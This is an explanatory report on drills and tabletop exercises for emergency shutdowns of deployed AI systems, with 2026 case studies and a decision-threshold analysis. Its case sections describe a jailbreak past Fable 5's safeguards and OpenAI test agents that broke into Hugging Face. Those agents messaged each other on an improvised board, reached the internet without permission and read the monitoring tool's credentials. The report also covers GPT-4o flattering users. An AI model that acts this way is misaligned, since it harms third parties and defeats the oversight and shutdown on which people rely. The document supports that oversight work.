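# Rehearsing the Emergency Shutdown of Deployed AI Systems: Drills and Tabletop Exercises

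## What an emergency shutdown involves and how it can be rehearsed

An emergency shutdown of an AI system means stopping a running system quickly, outside normal release procedures, because someone believes that it is causing serious harm or is about to. Journalists and legislators usually call the means of doing so a kill switch. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) compares the idea to the safety systems that halt a refinery or chemical plant when conditions become dangerous. Nuclear reactors and elevators have emergency stops too, and such systems have existed for decades. An AI service is awkward to stop because it runs in many places at once, several companies usually share control of it, and other people's work may depend on it by the time someone wants to shut it down. A written procedure is therefore weak evidence that a company could manage a shutdown in an emergency,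 and drills and tabletop exercises are ways to find out beforehand.

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent (a model that takes actions as well as answering questions), and 2,000 companies use it to pay their suppliers. At seven on a Friday evening, it begins sending money to the wrong accounts. The first complaint goes to a customer's help desk, which closed at six. By eight, an engineer on call at the developer can see that something is wrong but has no authority to cut off 2,000 paying customers, and the executive who does is on a plane. Around ten, somebody halts the agent on the developer's own servers. If each company's agent makes one payment a minute, that is 360,000 payments in three hours. The copies that a cloud company sells keep running, and payments already in the banks' queues will go out on Saturday morning. Some customers no longer employ anyone who knows how to pay suppliers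 by hand, and all of them want to know when the service will be back.

The events of that evening could happen with an ordinary AI system. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) opens with two real cases from the summer of 2026. In the first, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, withdrew two of them from every user after a US government order. In the second, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, needed four days to trace an intrusion at another company to its own agents.

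### How a deployed model runs

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. A server runs the model by loading a copy of this file into its chips' memory and computing a reply to each request. A popular model runs as many identical copies in several data centres, and software sends each request to a free copy. Unplugging one machine barely affects the service, because the others take over its requests.

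Customers don't access the copies directly. Their software sends requests through an interface, usually an API (application programming interface), with a key that identifies the account. The developer can refuse requests at the interface, for one account or for all. Refusing requests is different from halting the computation behind them. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, lists the two as separate abilities that large providers would have to maintain. The difference matters most for agents, because their jobs can run for hours without a new request from anyone.

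Users can often reach the same model through more than one service. *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that Anthropic offers Claude through its own API and through the cloud platforms Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Shutting down Anthropic's own API would not necessarily cut off a customer who uses Claude through Amazon. More generally, according to Perez, the developer, the deployer (the company that runs the model in a product or service) and the infrastructure operator can each stop only part of an agent system.

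Agents also hold passwords and tokens. A model by itself only produces output. When an agent sends an email, as Perez explains, the model outputs a request, and an ordinary program with access to the mail account carries it out. Staff can therefore stop the agent, whatever the model produces, by revoking the token, closing the account or cutting the connection. But tasks already scheduled and instructions already sent survive the halt, and somebody has to find and cancel each one. The agent may also have handed parts of its job to sub-agents, and a stop may require action on every one of them, according to an observation cited by the legal scholar Noam Kolt. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on agents, addresses this problem with a design in which revoking one credential voids every credential derived from it. The operator of a particular service has to test whether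 it works that way.

### The shutdown chain

The Friday evening went wrong in several different places, and it is easier to rehearse them once they have names. Six steps lead from the first warning to a safe restart:

1. Notice: a person or an automatic monitor recognises that the system is doing harm or is about to, and the warning reaches someone who can act on it.
2. Decide: someone with the right to order a stop chooses what to stop and gives the order.
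3. Switch off: staff carry out the order everywhere the system runs or holds credentials.
4. Confirm: someone checks that no copy is still running and that no leftover task will go through.
5. Cope without the system: the people and companies that relied on it carry on by other means.
6. Restart: someone establishes that the danger has passed, and staff bring the service back.

The second step depends on decision rights, the written rule for who may order a shutdown and whose agreement, if any, they need. In the example, the rule existed, but the person it named was on a plane.

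The first four steps happen in sequence, so the time to confirmed stop is the sum of their durations, measured from the first valid warning until someone has verified that no copy is still running. A switch that worked in ten seconds instead of ten minutes would have helped the 2,000 companies very little, because most of the developer's three hours passed before anybody touched the switch. The required speed depends on the system. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) sets the requirement that detection and intervention together take less time than the AI system takes over any action that matters for safety. A shutdown process that includes a telephone call cannot meet that standard for an agent that pays an invoice in one second. Such an agent needs either a speed limit or an automatic first stop, with people deciding afterwards.

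Feldgoise and colleagues list what anyone issuing a shutdown order may have to find out: where the incident originates, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. These questions cover the first four steps well but leave out coping and restarting. Both affect the decision from the beginning, because an executive who expects customers to be helpless without the service will hesitate to turn it off.

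### Stops short of a full shutdown

The person deciding seldom has to choose between everything and nothing. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, gave that name to the restrictions a developer can place on a model after release, and sorted them into five kinds:

- User restrictions block particular people or groups, or keep access only for an approved list.
- Frequency limits cap the number of prompts, calls to other software, users or applications.
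- Feature restrictions remove part of what the model can do, for instance by filtering its output, shortening the text it can take into account or stopping it from setting itself new sub-goals.
- Use restrictions bar the model from high-stakes applications or from tools such as a web browser.
- Shutdown ranges from taking the model off the market, through cutting power to the machines, to destroying the model or forbidding its return until independent reviewers approve.

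A rollback, which replaces the running model with an earlier version, can make a shutdown less disruptive. It works only if the earlier version does not have the same fault. O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer who cannot tell whether it does may have to withdraw older versions too.

Two hypothetical cases in O'Brien and colleagues' paper show why choosing restrictions takes judgement. In one, people misuse agents built on a company's model to destabilise a small country's government. The company reduces the number of prompts allowed per hour for everyone except pre-approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. In the other, attackers have learned to bypass a model's filters and are extracting instructions for a dangerous pathogen. The company considers the same exception but rejects it because the attackers could break into the approved accounts. Staff would have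 to recognise this difference during an emergency meeting. O'Brien and colleagues would trigger some restrictions automatically when failure is rapid, but keep manual triggers for problems the monitors miss and cases that need careful thought.

Full shutdown is the response that does the most harm to third parties. It can break the applications that customers have built on the model, and in some industries people could die as a result. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, but these early precedents are a poor guide to that harm because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, not much else depended on either system yet. For a service with established customers, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* requires that the deployment never create dependencies that prevent a safe rollback or emergency shutdown.

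The graded approach has gained acceptance, at least in principle. The U.S. House of Representatives bill includes a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", with the added option of switching to a backup system or an earlier version. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on models in use, describes similar escalating steps for the platforms that serve them: slowing access, suspending a customer, retiring a model version, and terminating the platform. It found four vendors that offer this, each only in part.

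All of these measures require the developer to control access to the model. Once a developer has published the weights, anyone can download them and run a copy on their own machines, where the developer cannot shut it down. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their framework because they consider the restrictions largely unenforceable there. In their pathogen case, the attackers craft their attacks with a different company's leaked model, and the victim can close its own service but cannot recall the leaked one. A company that hosts a downloaded model can still stop its own copy, and can rehearse doing so. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, the journalist Peter Hall quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, who considers a local cutoff "probably technically trivial" and a global one almost impossible. Vermeer says that even containment requires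 defenders to know where the system is running. Shutdown drills therefore concern systems that an identifiable organisation operates.

### Forms of rehearsal

People may fail to use an emergency stop even when the hazard is plainly visible and anyone is allowed to press the button. In February 2026, as Perez recounts, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. For more than twenty minutes riders passed him, and none pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone used the stop within about two minutes. Two incidents are too few to show that the campaign made the difference.

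Governments have written manuals on closing that gap for other emergencies. The British Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024) starts from the principle that nobody can rely on a plan until people have exercised it and found it workable. Most of the vocabulary comes from two American guides. The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020) was written for emergency services and public authorities, and the *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) covers computer systems.

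In a tabletop exercise, participants sit in a room and talk through their response to an imagined emergency without operating any equipment. A facilitator presents the scenario, asks questions, and may change the situation with injects, which are pieces of new information prepared in advance. In one example from Grance and colleagues, participants learn that the vehicle carrying the backup tapes is stuck in traffic and will be three hours late. They suggest that the exercise last two to four hours for senior staff and up to eight for operational staff, with the two groups meeting separately at first.

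In a functional exercise, staff work at their posts and use their real alarms, call lists and decision procedures in real or nearly real time, but the consequences are simulated. The exercise often begins with a telephone call. Other people play outside parties, such as customers or the police. The exercise can last from several hours to several days.

In a live drill, staff operate the real mechanism on a running system or part of one. The guides use different terms for this. Grance and colleagues call it a "test", which has measurable results, and their examples include cutting the power to a system and timing a chain of calls to see whether it reaches everyone. The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* distinguishes a "drill", which checks a single function, usually within one organisation, from a "full-scale exercise", in which several organisations move real people and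 equipment. AI shutdowns often need a full-scale exercise because they can involve several organisations. The Friday evening case involved a developer, a cloud company and 2,000 customers, whereas the guide by Grance and colleagues covers only single organisations.

Set against the six steps, the three forms reach different parts of the chain:

| Step | Tabletop exercise | Functional exercise | Live drill |
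|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | No: the facilitator announces the problem | Yes, if the warning comes through the real alarms | Partly: organisers can plant a harmless fault, but not real harm |
| Decide | Partly: shows who believes they may decide, not how fast they would | Yes for speed and for reaching people; the real cost of a stop is missing | Only if the order is part of the drill and nobody has settled it beforehand |
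| Switch off | No | No: the stop is simulated | Yes, for the part of the system included |
| Confirm | No: shows only whether a method exists | Partly: staff practise the checks on invented data | Yes, for the part included |
| Cope without the system | Partly: reveals users who have no fallback | Partly: users can try out their procedures | Yes, if the service really goes away for them |
| Restart | Partly: conditions and approvals | Partly: the approval procedure | Yes for the technical restart; no for judging whether a real danger has passed |

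Any of these can be announced or unannounced, and the choice affects some steps far more than others. They are normally announced, and Grance and colleagues advise sending participants a written invitation as early as possible. Advance notice does little harm to a test of the switch itself, because servers respond to a command in the same way whether or not anyone expected it. But it spoils a test of whether staff notice a problem, and much of a test of how they decide what to do, since an executive who knows the date will make sure to be available. As a middle course, according to the Cabinet Office, planners who want to rehearse readiness to respond may describe the scenario beforehand only in the vaguest terms.

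Unannounced drills carry risks. Staff who mistake a drill for a real emergency may shut down systems that the organisers meant to leave running. A real emergency may also begin during the drill, in which case Grance and colleagues require the exercise director to end the drill at once. Organisers can limit these risks by warning the cloud company and the customers whose service will stop, so that only the developer's on-call staff are surprised.

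## Two AI shutdowns in 2026, step by step

Companies that shut down an AI system rarely publish enough timing details for outsiders to work out how long each step took. Perez's two cases from the summer of 2026 are partial exceptions. In June, Anthropic withdrew two models from the public under a government order that it thought mistaken. In July, OpenAI shut down a family of research models after its agents had broken into another company, and it was still finding copies ten days after the alert that triggered the response. Anthropic's shutdown took hours and OpenAI's took days, but that difference means little without knowing what each company was doing during that time.

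### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 as a general-use version of a more capable model, Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes safeguards meant to keep Fable's users away from Mythos's powerful cybersecurity abilities. By Thursday 11 June, researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day.

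Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source at Anthropic who said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter imposing export controls followed at about 5:30 p.m., or at 5:21 p.m. according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., according to Axios.

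IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), a copy of the notice on Anthropic's status page, is timestamped 12:50 a.m. on 13 June, which is 8:50 p.m. Eastern the previous evening if the site uses universal time. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) preserves a 9:26 p.m. Eastern notice in which Amazon tells its cloud customers that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access in all regions.

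| Eastern time, 12 June | Event | Time since the call |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | 0 |
| 2:30 p.m. | The deadline passes | 1 h 30 min |
| 5:21 p.m. | The export-control letter arrives | 4 h 21 min |
| 8:50 p.m. (probably) | Anthropic announces the suspension on its status page | 7 h 50 min |
| 9:26 p.m. | Amazon announces Anthropic's request to revoke access | 8 h 26 min |
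| About 10 p.m. | Users have lost access | about 9 h |

The first and last times are nine hours apart, six times as long as the officials had allowed. Anthropic spent the first four hours and 21 minutes arguing that it should not have to use its off switch at all, so the total does not measure how fast the switch works. The argument may have continued after that, since Axios reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others at the company were still talking to the administration after learning that the controls were coming.

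The remaining four hours and 39 minutes, from the letter to the loss of access, are an upper limit on the switching time, provided that nobody started early. The switching probably took less time than that, because somebody also had to read the letter, work out how to comply, warn partners and write a public statement. Staff may have cut off the models in the last ten minutes or spent the whole evening on it. The published times don't include the minute at which someone at Anthropic gave the order, which an outsider would need to calculate the switching time.

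Working out how to comply with the letter must have taken some thought, because the government hadn't ordered a full shutdown. The controls barred foreign nationals from both models. O'Brien and colleagues class that as a user restriction, the mildest kind of deployment correction for everyone outside the barred group. But the bar applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Herrera and Nolan report that the company had no effective way to verify its users' nationality. It therefore withdrew the models from everybody. A company can discover this kind of problem before an emergency by checking which groups of users it is able to cut off.

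Fable also had to be switched off in several places. Anthropic's status notice listed its own website and API. Amazon had to act on its cloud platform, and GitHub (2026), whose coding assistant Copilot had offered Fable since launch day, suspended the model across all Copilot products after Anthropic's announcement. The 36 minutes between Anthropic's notice and Amazon's might be a real lag in switching off, or one company may just have been slower to update a web page. The notices are evidence that the companies announced a stop, but they don't establish when the last request got through, and none records that anyone checked.

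#### The two sides' accounts

According to the government, Anthropic could have avoided the order. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way past the guardrails, and that the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports Sacks's claim that Amodei refused. Sacks also said, according to Tom's Hardware, that the administration issued the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had patched the flaw. Other officials described the order as a last resort after hours of requests, which one official said began early Friday, well before the 1 p.m. call. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the model or pause access.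 Officials singled out these models because they believed no other model had reached the level of Mythos.

Anthropic said the government had shown no reason for an order. A source close to the company told Axios that it had notified the government several times of the planned release and met no objection. The caller at 1 p.m. mentioned a "national security threat" without giving details, and the letter contained none either. Anthropic drew on a demonstration and a report that it believed to be the basis of the order, and concluded that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. This turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. The company argued that no provider can yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so a recall on these grounds would halt new releases across the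 industry. It complied with the order and accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute.

An outsider can't settle this. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, thought the government's response was out of proportion to it. But according to Nolan, the news site Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had for this. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company.

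The time to confirmed stop is hard to measure here because it runs from the first valid warning, and the two sides disagree about whether there was one. If the government is right, the measurement starts on Friday morning at the latest, and perhaps when Amazon first told Anthropic. If Anthropic is right, there was no valid warning, only a legal order at 5:21 p.m. Neither side describes anyone trying and failing to switch the models off. The delay that both describe was in deciding, so a faster switch would not have shortened it.

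Restoring access took much longer. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, quotes the company's promise to make Fable available again worldwide the next day. It had done so by 1 July, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The gap from 12 June to 1 July is 19 days, not the two weeks given in that title. Those days were also taken up by negotiation, so they too are a poor guide to how quickly Anthropic can restart a model.

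### OpenAI's research models, July 2026

In the second case, everyone came to agree that there was an emergency. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were not part of any public product. The model that did most of the damage was an internal research prototype that OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, but these were test copies with reduced safeguards. Nobody outside the company relied on the systems that OpenAI then shut down, so the company lacked the strongest reason to hesitate, and the shutdown only delayed research.

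Even so, the response took weeks to begin. The fullest record is the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, which includes a table of events timed to the minute in universal time.

#### Warnings before 19 July

In late May, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders correctly traced it to a run of ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

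The next warning was an outage late on 4 July, when heavy use by the agents brought down an internal service that supplied software to the test environment. While restoring it the next day, responders found signs that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it, and they opened a security incident at 19:50. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 on 6 July, five hours and 26 minutes after opening the incident. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents had outside access again at 00:06 on 8 July, 46 hours and 50 minutes after the rebuilt service came up and at most about a day after the evaluations resumed.

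The staff quickly fixed the service that the agents were abusing, but the shutdown failed because they then let the agents back in. They had gone through the steps of switching off and restarting without anyone deciding that the models were the problem.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand what communication between the agents implied. A team at OpenAI had seen some of this communication in May, almost six weeks earlier, but the warning had not reached the people who could act on it. OpenAI judged itself slightly differently in the two accounts it published on the same day. It wrote in the technical report that the early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the shorter account that they "should have".

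The advice of 27 June is harder to judge, since that alert did reach people who could act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts it among the signs that OpenAI failed to act on. But models in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so staff who saw what looked like an attack might reasonably have assumed it was part of the test. A more sensitive alarm would not have helped them, but a rule specifying what the agents could do before somebody had to stop the run might have.

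#### From the alert to the stop

The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate, because a week passed between the breach and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were responsible.

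The alert that finally led to a stop came at 12:03 on 19 July, again from the security monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In the meantime, according to the table of events, agents read 956 stored secrets at 14:43, including the monitoring tool's own credentials. Under the rule in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff are expected to pause an activity when they cannot dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. If staff had been following that rule, they would have stopped the runs about five hours sooner.

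By 20 July OpenAI had blocked any new ExploitGym runs, and that same day it connected its investigation with Hugging Face's. The two companies found that they had been looking at the same stolen credentials.

The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends, and Anthropic's letter arrived on a Friday evening. The 5 July alert came just after the Independence Day holiday, and the 19 July alert came at about five in the morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Four cases can't show that the timing slowed anyone down, but they suggest that a drill announced for ten o'clock on a Tuesday is easier than what these companies had to do.

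OpenAI had also built software to monitor models' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, but had not applied it to these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company ran the check knowing what there was to find, and it had already used the incident to improve its monitors. A page also might not have led to a shutdown, since responders received one on 27 June and left the run going.

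#### Finding the last copy

After the first stop, OpenAI spent ten days finding out what else was running. By 23 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, staff had reported that all workloads involving the family of research models were shut down, and the company had locked away the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference (running a model to get output) related to the main model and models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint (a version of a model saved during training) from the same family, which had been handling little traffic.

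If every workload had stopped by 23 July, nothing from that family should have been left to find on 29 July. The step on 25 July is easier to explain, since it extended to derived models that the earlier count may have left out. The checkpoint found on 29 July was a failure of the fourth step in the chain, confirming. "Reported shut down" means that people said they had stopped what they knew about. This copy was probably easy to overlook because it had little traffic, so anyone searching for activity would have come to it last. Finding it reliably requires a complete list of copies that someone kept before the emergency.

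The day before that discovery, OpenAI had publicly announced that the prototype was deactivated, encrypted and closed to researchers. This may have been true of the prototype, but a reader could have wrongly concluded that the shutdown was over.

The last known shutdown came ten days after the alert of 19 July, 32 days after the alert of 27 June, and about nine weeks after the observations in late May. The June alert is arguably the first valid warning, since it was correct and reached people who could have stopped the run. Counting from that alert, 22 of the 32 days passed before anyone began to switch off the models.

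### A product rollback for comparison

Both cases are unusual, one because the government was involved and the other because the models had no customers. OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 was closer to routine. GPT-4o was then a main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

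OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It monitored early use for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on Tuesday that the rollback was complete for free users but not yet for paying ones, as quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. The rollback ended about four days after the release finished.

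This is the only one of the three cases with a published duration for the switch, and nobody disputed the decision while it was under way. The switch took 24 hours, which is slow for an emergency stop. OpenAI explains that it took that long to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. It was also replacing one working model with another for hundreds of millions of people. Refusing all requests to GPT-4o would presumably have been much faster, but it would have left those people without a working model. The slower pace was tolerable because the quick change to the prompt had already brought the worst of the behaviour under control.

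OpenAI had also set aside a warning before the release it rolled back. Some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The formal evaluations, none of which measured sycophancy, looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. OpenAI released it, and later called that the wrong decision. As on 27 June the following year, people who could have acted on a correct warning found a reasonable-sounding argument for carrying on.

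### Which delays a drill could have exposed

It is easy to design a drill for an emergency that has already happened, so a fairer test is whether an ordinary drill, designed without knowledge of the incident, would probably have turned up the weakness. Somebody planning an exercise at OpenAI in May 2026, for example, would not have known to ask about a message board run by agents.

The overlooked checkpoint would have been the easiest problem to find in a drill. Without a crisis or special scenario, staff could have picked any family of models, ordered a complete stop, and asked a second team to look for anything the shutdown had missed. A tabletop exercise on partial shutdowns could also have revealed that Anthropic was unable to sort users by nationality, as soon as somebody proposed cutting off one country.

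Errors of judgement are harder to expose in an exercise. People who know they are in one expect the alert to signal danger, so they are likely to stop a run they would have left going on an ordinary Saturday. Organisers can reduce this effect by mixing harmless alerts with dangerous ones over several weeks. They can't easily reproduce Anthropic's position on 12 June, when the company believed the danger did not exist and that complying would hurt hundreds of millions of users.

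| Delay | Step in the chain | Could a drill have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 4 h 21 min from the call to the letter | Deciding | Partly. A tabletop exercise could show whether anyone had settled how to answer a disputed government demand, but could not settle the dispute. |
| Anthropic: about 4 h 39 min from the letter to loss of access | Deciding and switching off, in unknown shares | Yes for switching off: a live drill would time it separately. A tabletop exercise could reveal the missing nationality check. |
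| Anthropic: 36 min between its own notice and Amazon's | Switching off, if it was a real lag | Yes, in a live drill that included the cloud company. |
| OpenAI: almost six weeks in which the May observations did not reach the leaders of the July response | Noticing | Yes. In a functional exercise, organisers could give a research team a similar observation and see how far it travelled. |
| OpenAI: 22 days from the alert of 27 June to the first stop | Deciding | Partly. Ambiguous alerts could show that staff had no agreed threshold, if participants did not treat every alert as real. |
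| OpenAI: 46 h 50 min from the rebuilt service to renewed outside access | Confirming, before a restart | Partly. An exercise could show that nobody had to prove the agents contained before restarting, but would probably not find the unknown flaw. |
| OpenAI: 5 h 34 min from the alert of 19 July to the first stop | Deciding | Yes, in an unannounced functional exercise at a weekend. |
| OpenAI: six days from "all workloads" shut down to the last checkpoint | Confirming | Yes, in a live drill with an independent search for remaining copies. |
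| GPT-4o: two days from full release to recognising the problem | Noticing | Unlikely. OpenAI had no measure of sycophancy, and a drill would have found that only if the planted fault happened to be flattery. |
| GPT-4o: up to a day from recognising the problem to starting the rollback | Deciding | Partly. A functional exercise could time the approvals, but not the reluctance to withdraw a new release. |
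| GPT-4o: about 24 h to complete the rollback | Switching off | Yes. A live drill could show how much of the day was caution and how much was unavoidable. |

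## Deciding to stop under time pressure

Much of the time lost in the shutdowns of 2026 went into deciding whether to stop. The person deciding has a warning that may be false. Stopping for a false alarm costs money and leaves customers without the service, while continuing through a real emergency prolongs the harm. How sure that person should be that the emergency is real before stopping depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other.

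### How sure is sure enough

Let p be the probability that the emergency is real, C the cost of a needless stop, and L the loss from failing to stop a real emergency, counting only what a stop would have saved. Someone who stops pays C if the alarm was false, so stopping costs (1 − p)C on average. Carrying on costs pL on average. Stopping is therefore the cheaper choice when pL is larger than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

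p > C / (C + L)

If a needless stop costs $20 million and a missed emergency costs $2 billion, stopping costs less on average once the chance of a real emergency exceeds 20 / 2,020, or about 1%. If responders put that chance at 5%, stopping costs $19 million on average and carrying on costs $100 million. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer gave doctors essentially the same rule in *Therapeutic Decision Making* (1975), for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain.

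People who follow this rule will look foolish most of the time. When the probability is just above 1%, about 99 stops in 100 turn out to be needless. These stops are justified because a hundred of them, at $20 million each, cost the same $2 billion as one missed emergency.

The inputs are guesses, but the decision is often the same even when the guesses are bad. If the loss is really $200 million, the threshold rises to 9%, and a responder who sees one chance in five should still stop. Whose losses are counted matters more. A company that expects to bear only $100 million of the $2 billion, because other people would bear the rest, would calculate a threshold of 17%. The formula also doesn't provide p, which was a large part of what Anthropic and the US government disagreed about in June 2026.

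So far the choice has been between stopping now and never stopping, but staff can usually investigate first and stop later. Suppose an investigation will give a definite answer after t hours. Waiting for it does no harm if the alarm is false, but allows harm H(t) if the alarm is real. The same comparison then gives a threshold of C / (C + H(t)) for stopping at once.

Say the harm is $1 million in the first hour and doubles every hour after that, and a needless stop still costs $20 million:

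| Hours until a definite answer | Harm done meanwhile, if the emergency is real | Stop at once if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $3 million | 87% |
| 4 | $15 million | 57% |
| 6 | $63 million | 24% |
| 8 | $255 million | 7% |
| 11 | $2,047 million | 1% |

A two-hour investigation is a good idea here unless the responders are already almost certain, but an eleven-hour investigation is as bad as never stopping. An investigation can run that long without anyone planning it, because people expect an answer within the hour, don't get one, and give themselves another hour. The harm from one more hour looks small compared with a $20 million stop until the harm has grown large.

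The table's figures also hold only if the harm began when the alarm sounded. If it began five hours earlier, the next two hours cost $96 million and the threshold for stopping at once drops from 87% to 17%. Responders rarely know when the harm began. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents had been active inside another company's systems for days before the alert that led to the stop.

Pausing the system can avoid much of this problem. If a pause for the two-hour investigation costs $1 million instead of $20 million, the threshold falls from 87% to 25%. Staff can then investigate while the system is paused, and a mistaken pause costs them little. This is a strong practical argument for having the milder deployment corrections ready.

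### Why people wait longer

People rarely work out a threshold during an emergency. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1986) examined 156 decision points from interviews with 26 experienced fire commanders about difficult incidents. The commanders compared two or more options at fewer than 12% of those points. At more than 80%, they recognised a familiar type of situation and took the usual action for it. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. In his later account, experts who have time also imagine how the action would play out, and change it if they foresee it going wrong.

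The study relied on what commanders remembered, and people may recall a decision as more immediate than it was. It also didn't measure whether they decided well. Klein later wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) with Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition. They agreed that quick recognition deserves trust only where the environment is regular enough to learn from and the person has had long practice with clear feedback. Fighting fires mostly meets both conditions, but stopping runaway AI agents doesn't, since almost nobody has dealt with more than one. An engineer facing a new kind of failure will probably mistake it for the ordinary fault it most resembles.

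People also tend to stick with a plan after the reasons for it no longer hold, which aviation researchers call plan-continuation bias. Dale Rhoda and Margita Pawlak (1999) studied it in *An Assessment of Thunderstorm Penetrations and Deviations by Commercial Aircraft in the Terminal Area* by matching flight tracks to weather radar around Dallas. They found 1,952 encounters between arriving aircraft and storms, and pilots flew through the storm in 1,310 of them, about two-thirds. Pilots were more likely to do so close to the airport, when running late, or when following another aircraft. This is better evidence than a collection of accidents because it includes flights that ended well, but that also makes it hard to say how many of the 1,310 decisions were mistakes.

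*The Role of Situation Assessment and Flight Experience*, a simulator experiment by Douglas Wiegmann, Juliana Goh and David O'Hare (2002), suggests that many people carry on when they should stop because they have misread the situation. Pilots met worsening weather either early or late in a flight. Those who met it early flew further into it before turning away, even though they had put less effort into the flight, and they judged the weather to be better than the other group did. Pilots with less experience also pressed on for longer. The usual explanation is that people hate to abandon an effort they have almost finished. The experiment doesn't rule this out, because a simulator can't frighten anyone or make them late for work. But urging people to be braver about stopping wouldn't correct a misreading of the situation.

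In *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton (1981) proposed a theory of how whole organisations react to threat. They argued that people take in less information, fall back on well-practised responses, and pass control up to fewer people. This works for familiar threats but fails for new ones. Their paper reviewed earlier research on individuals, groups and companies but contained no new experiment, and findings about stressed individuals may not apply to stressed companies. Later results are mixed. In *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, James Driskell and Eduardo Salas (1991) gave people a joint decision task with a partner of higher or lower status. Contrary to the claim that people under threat take in less information, stressed participants paid more attention to their partner's opinion, even when they held the higher rank.

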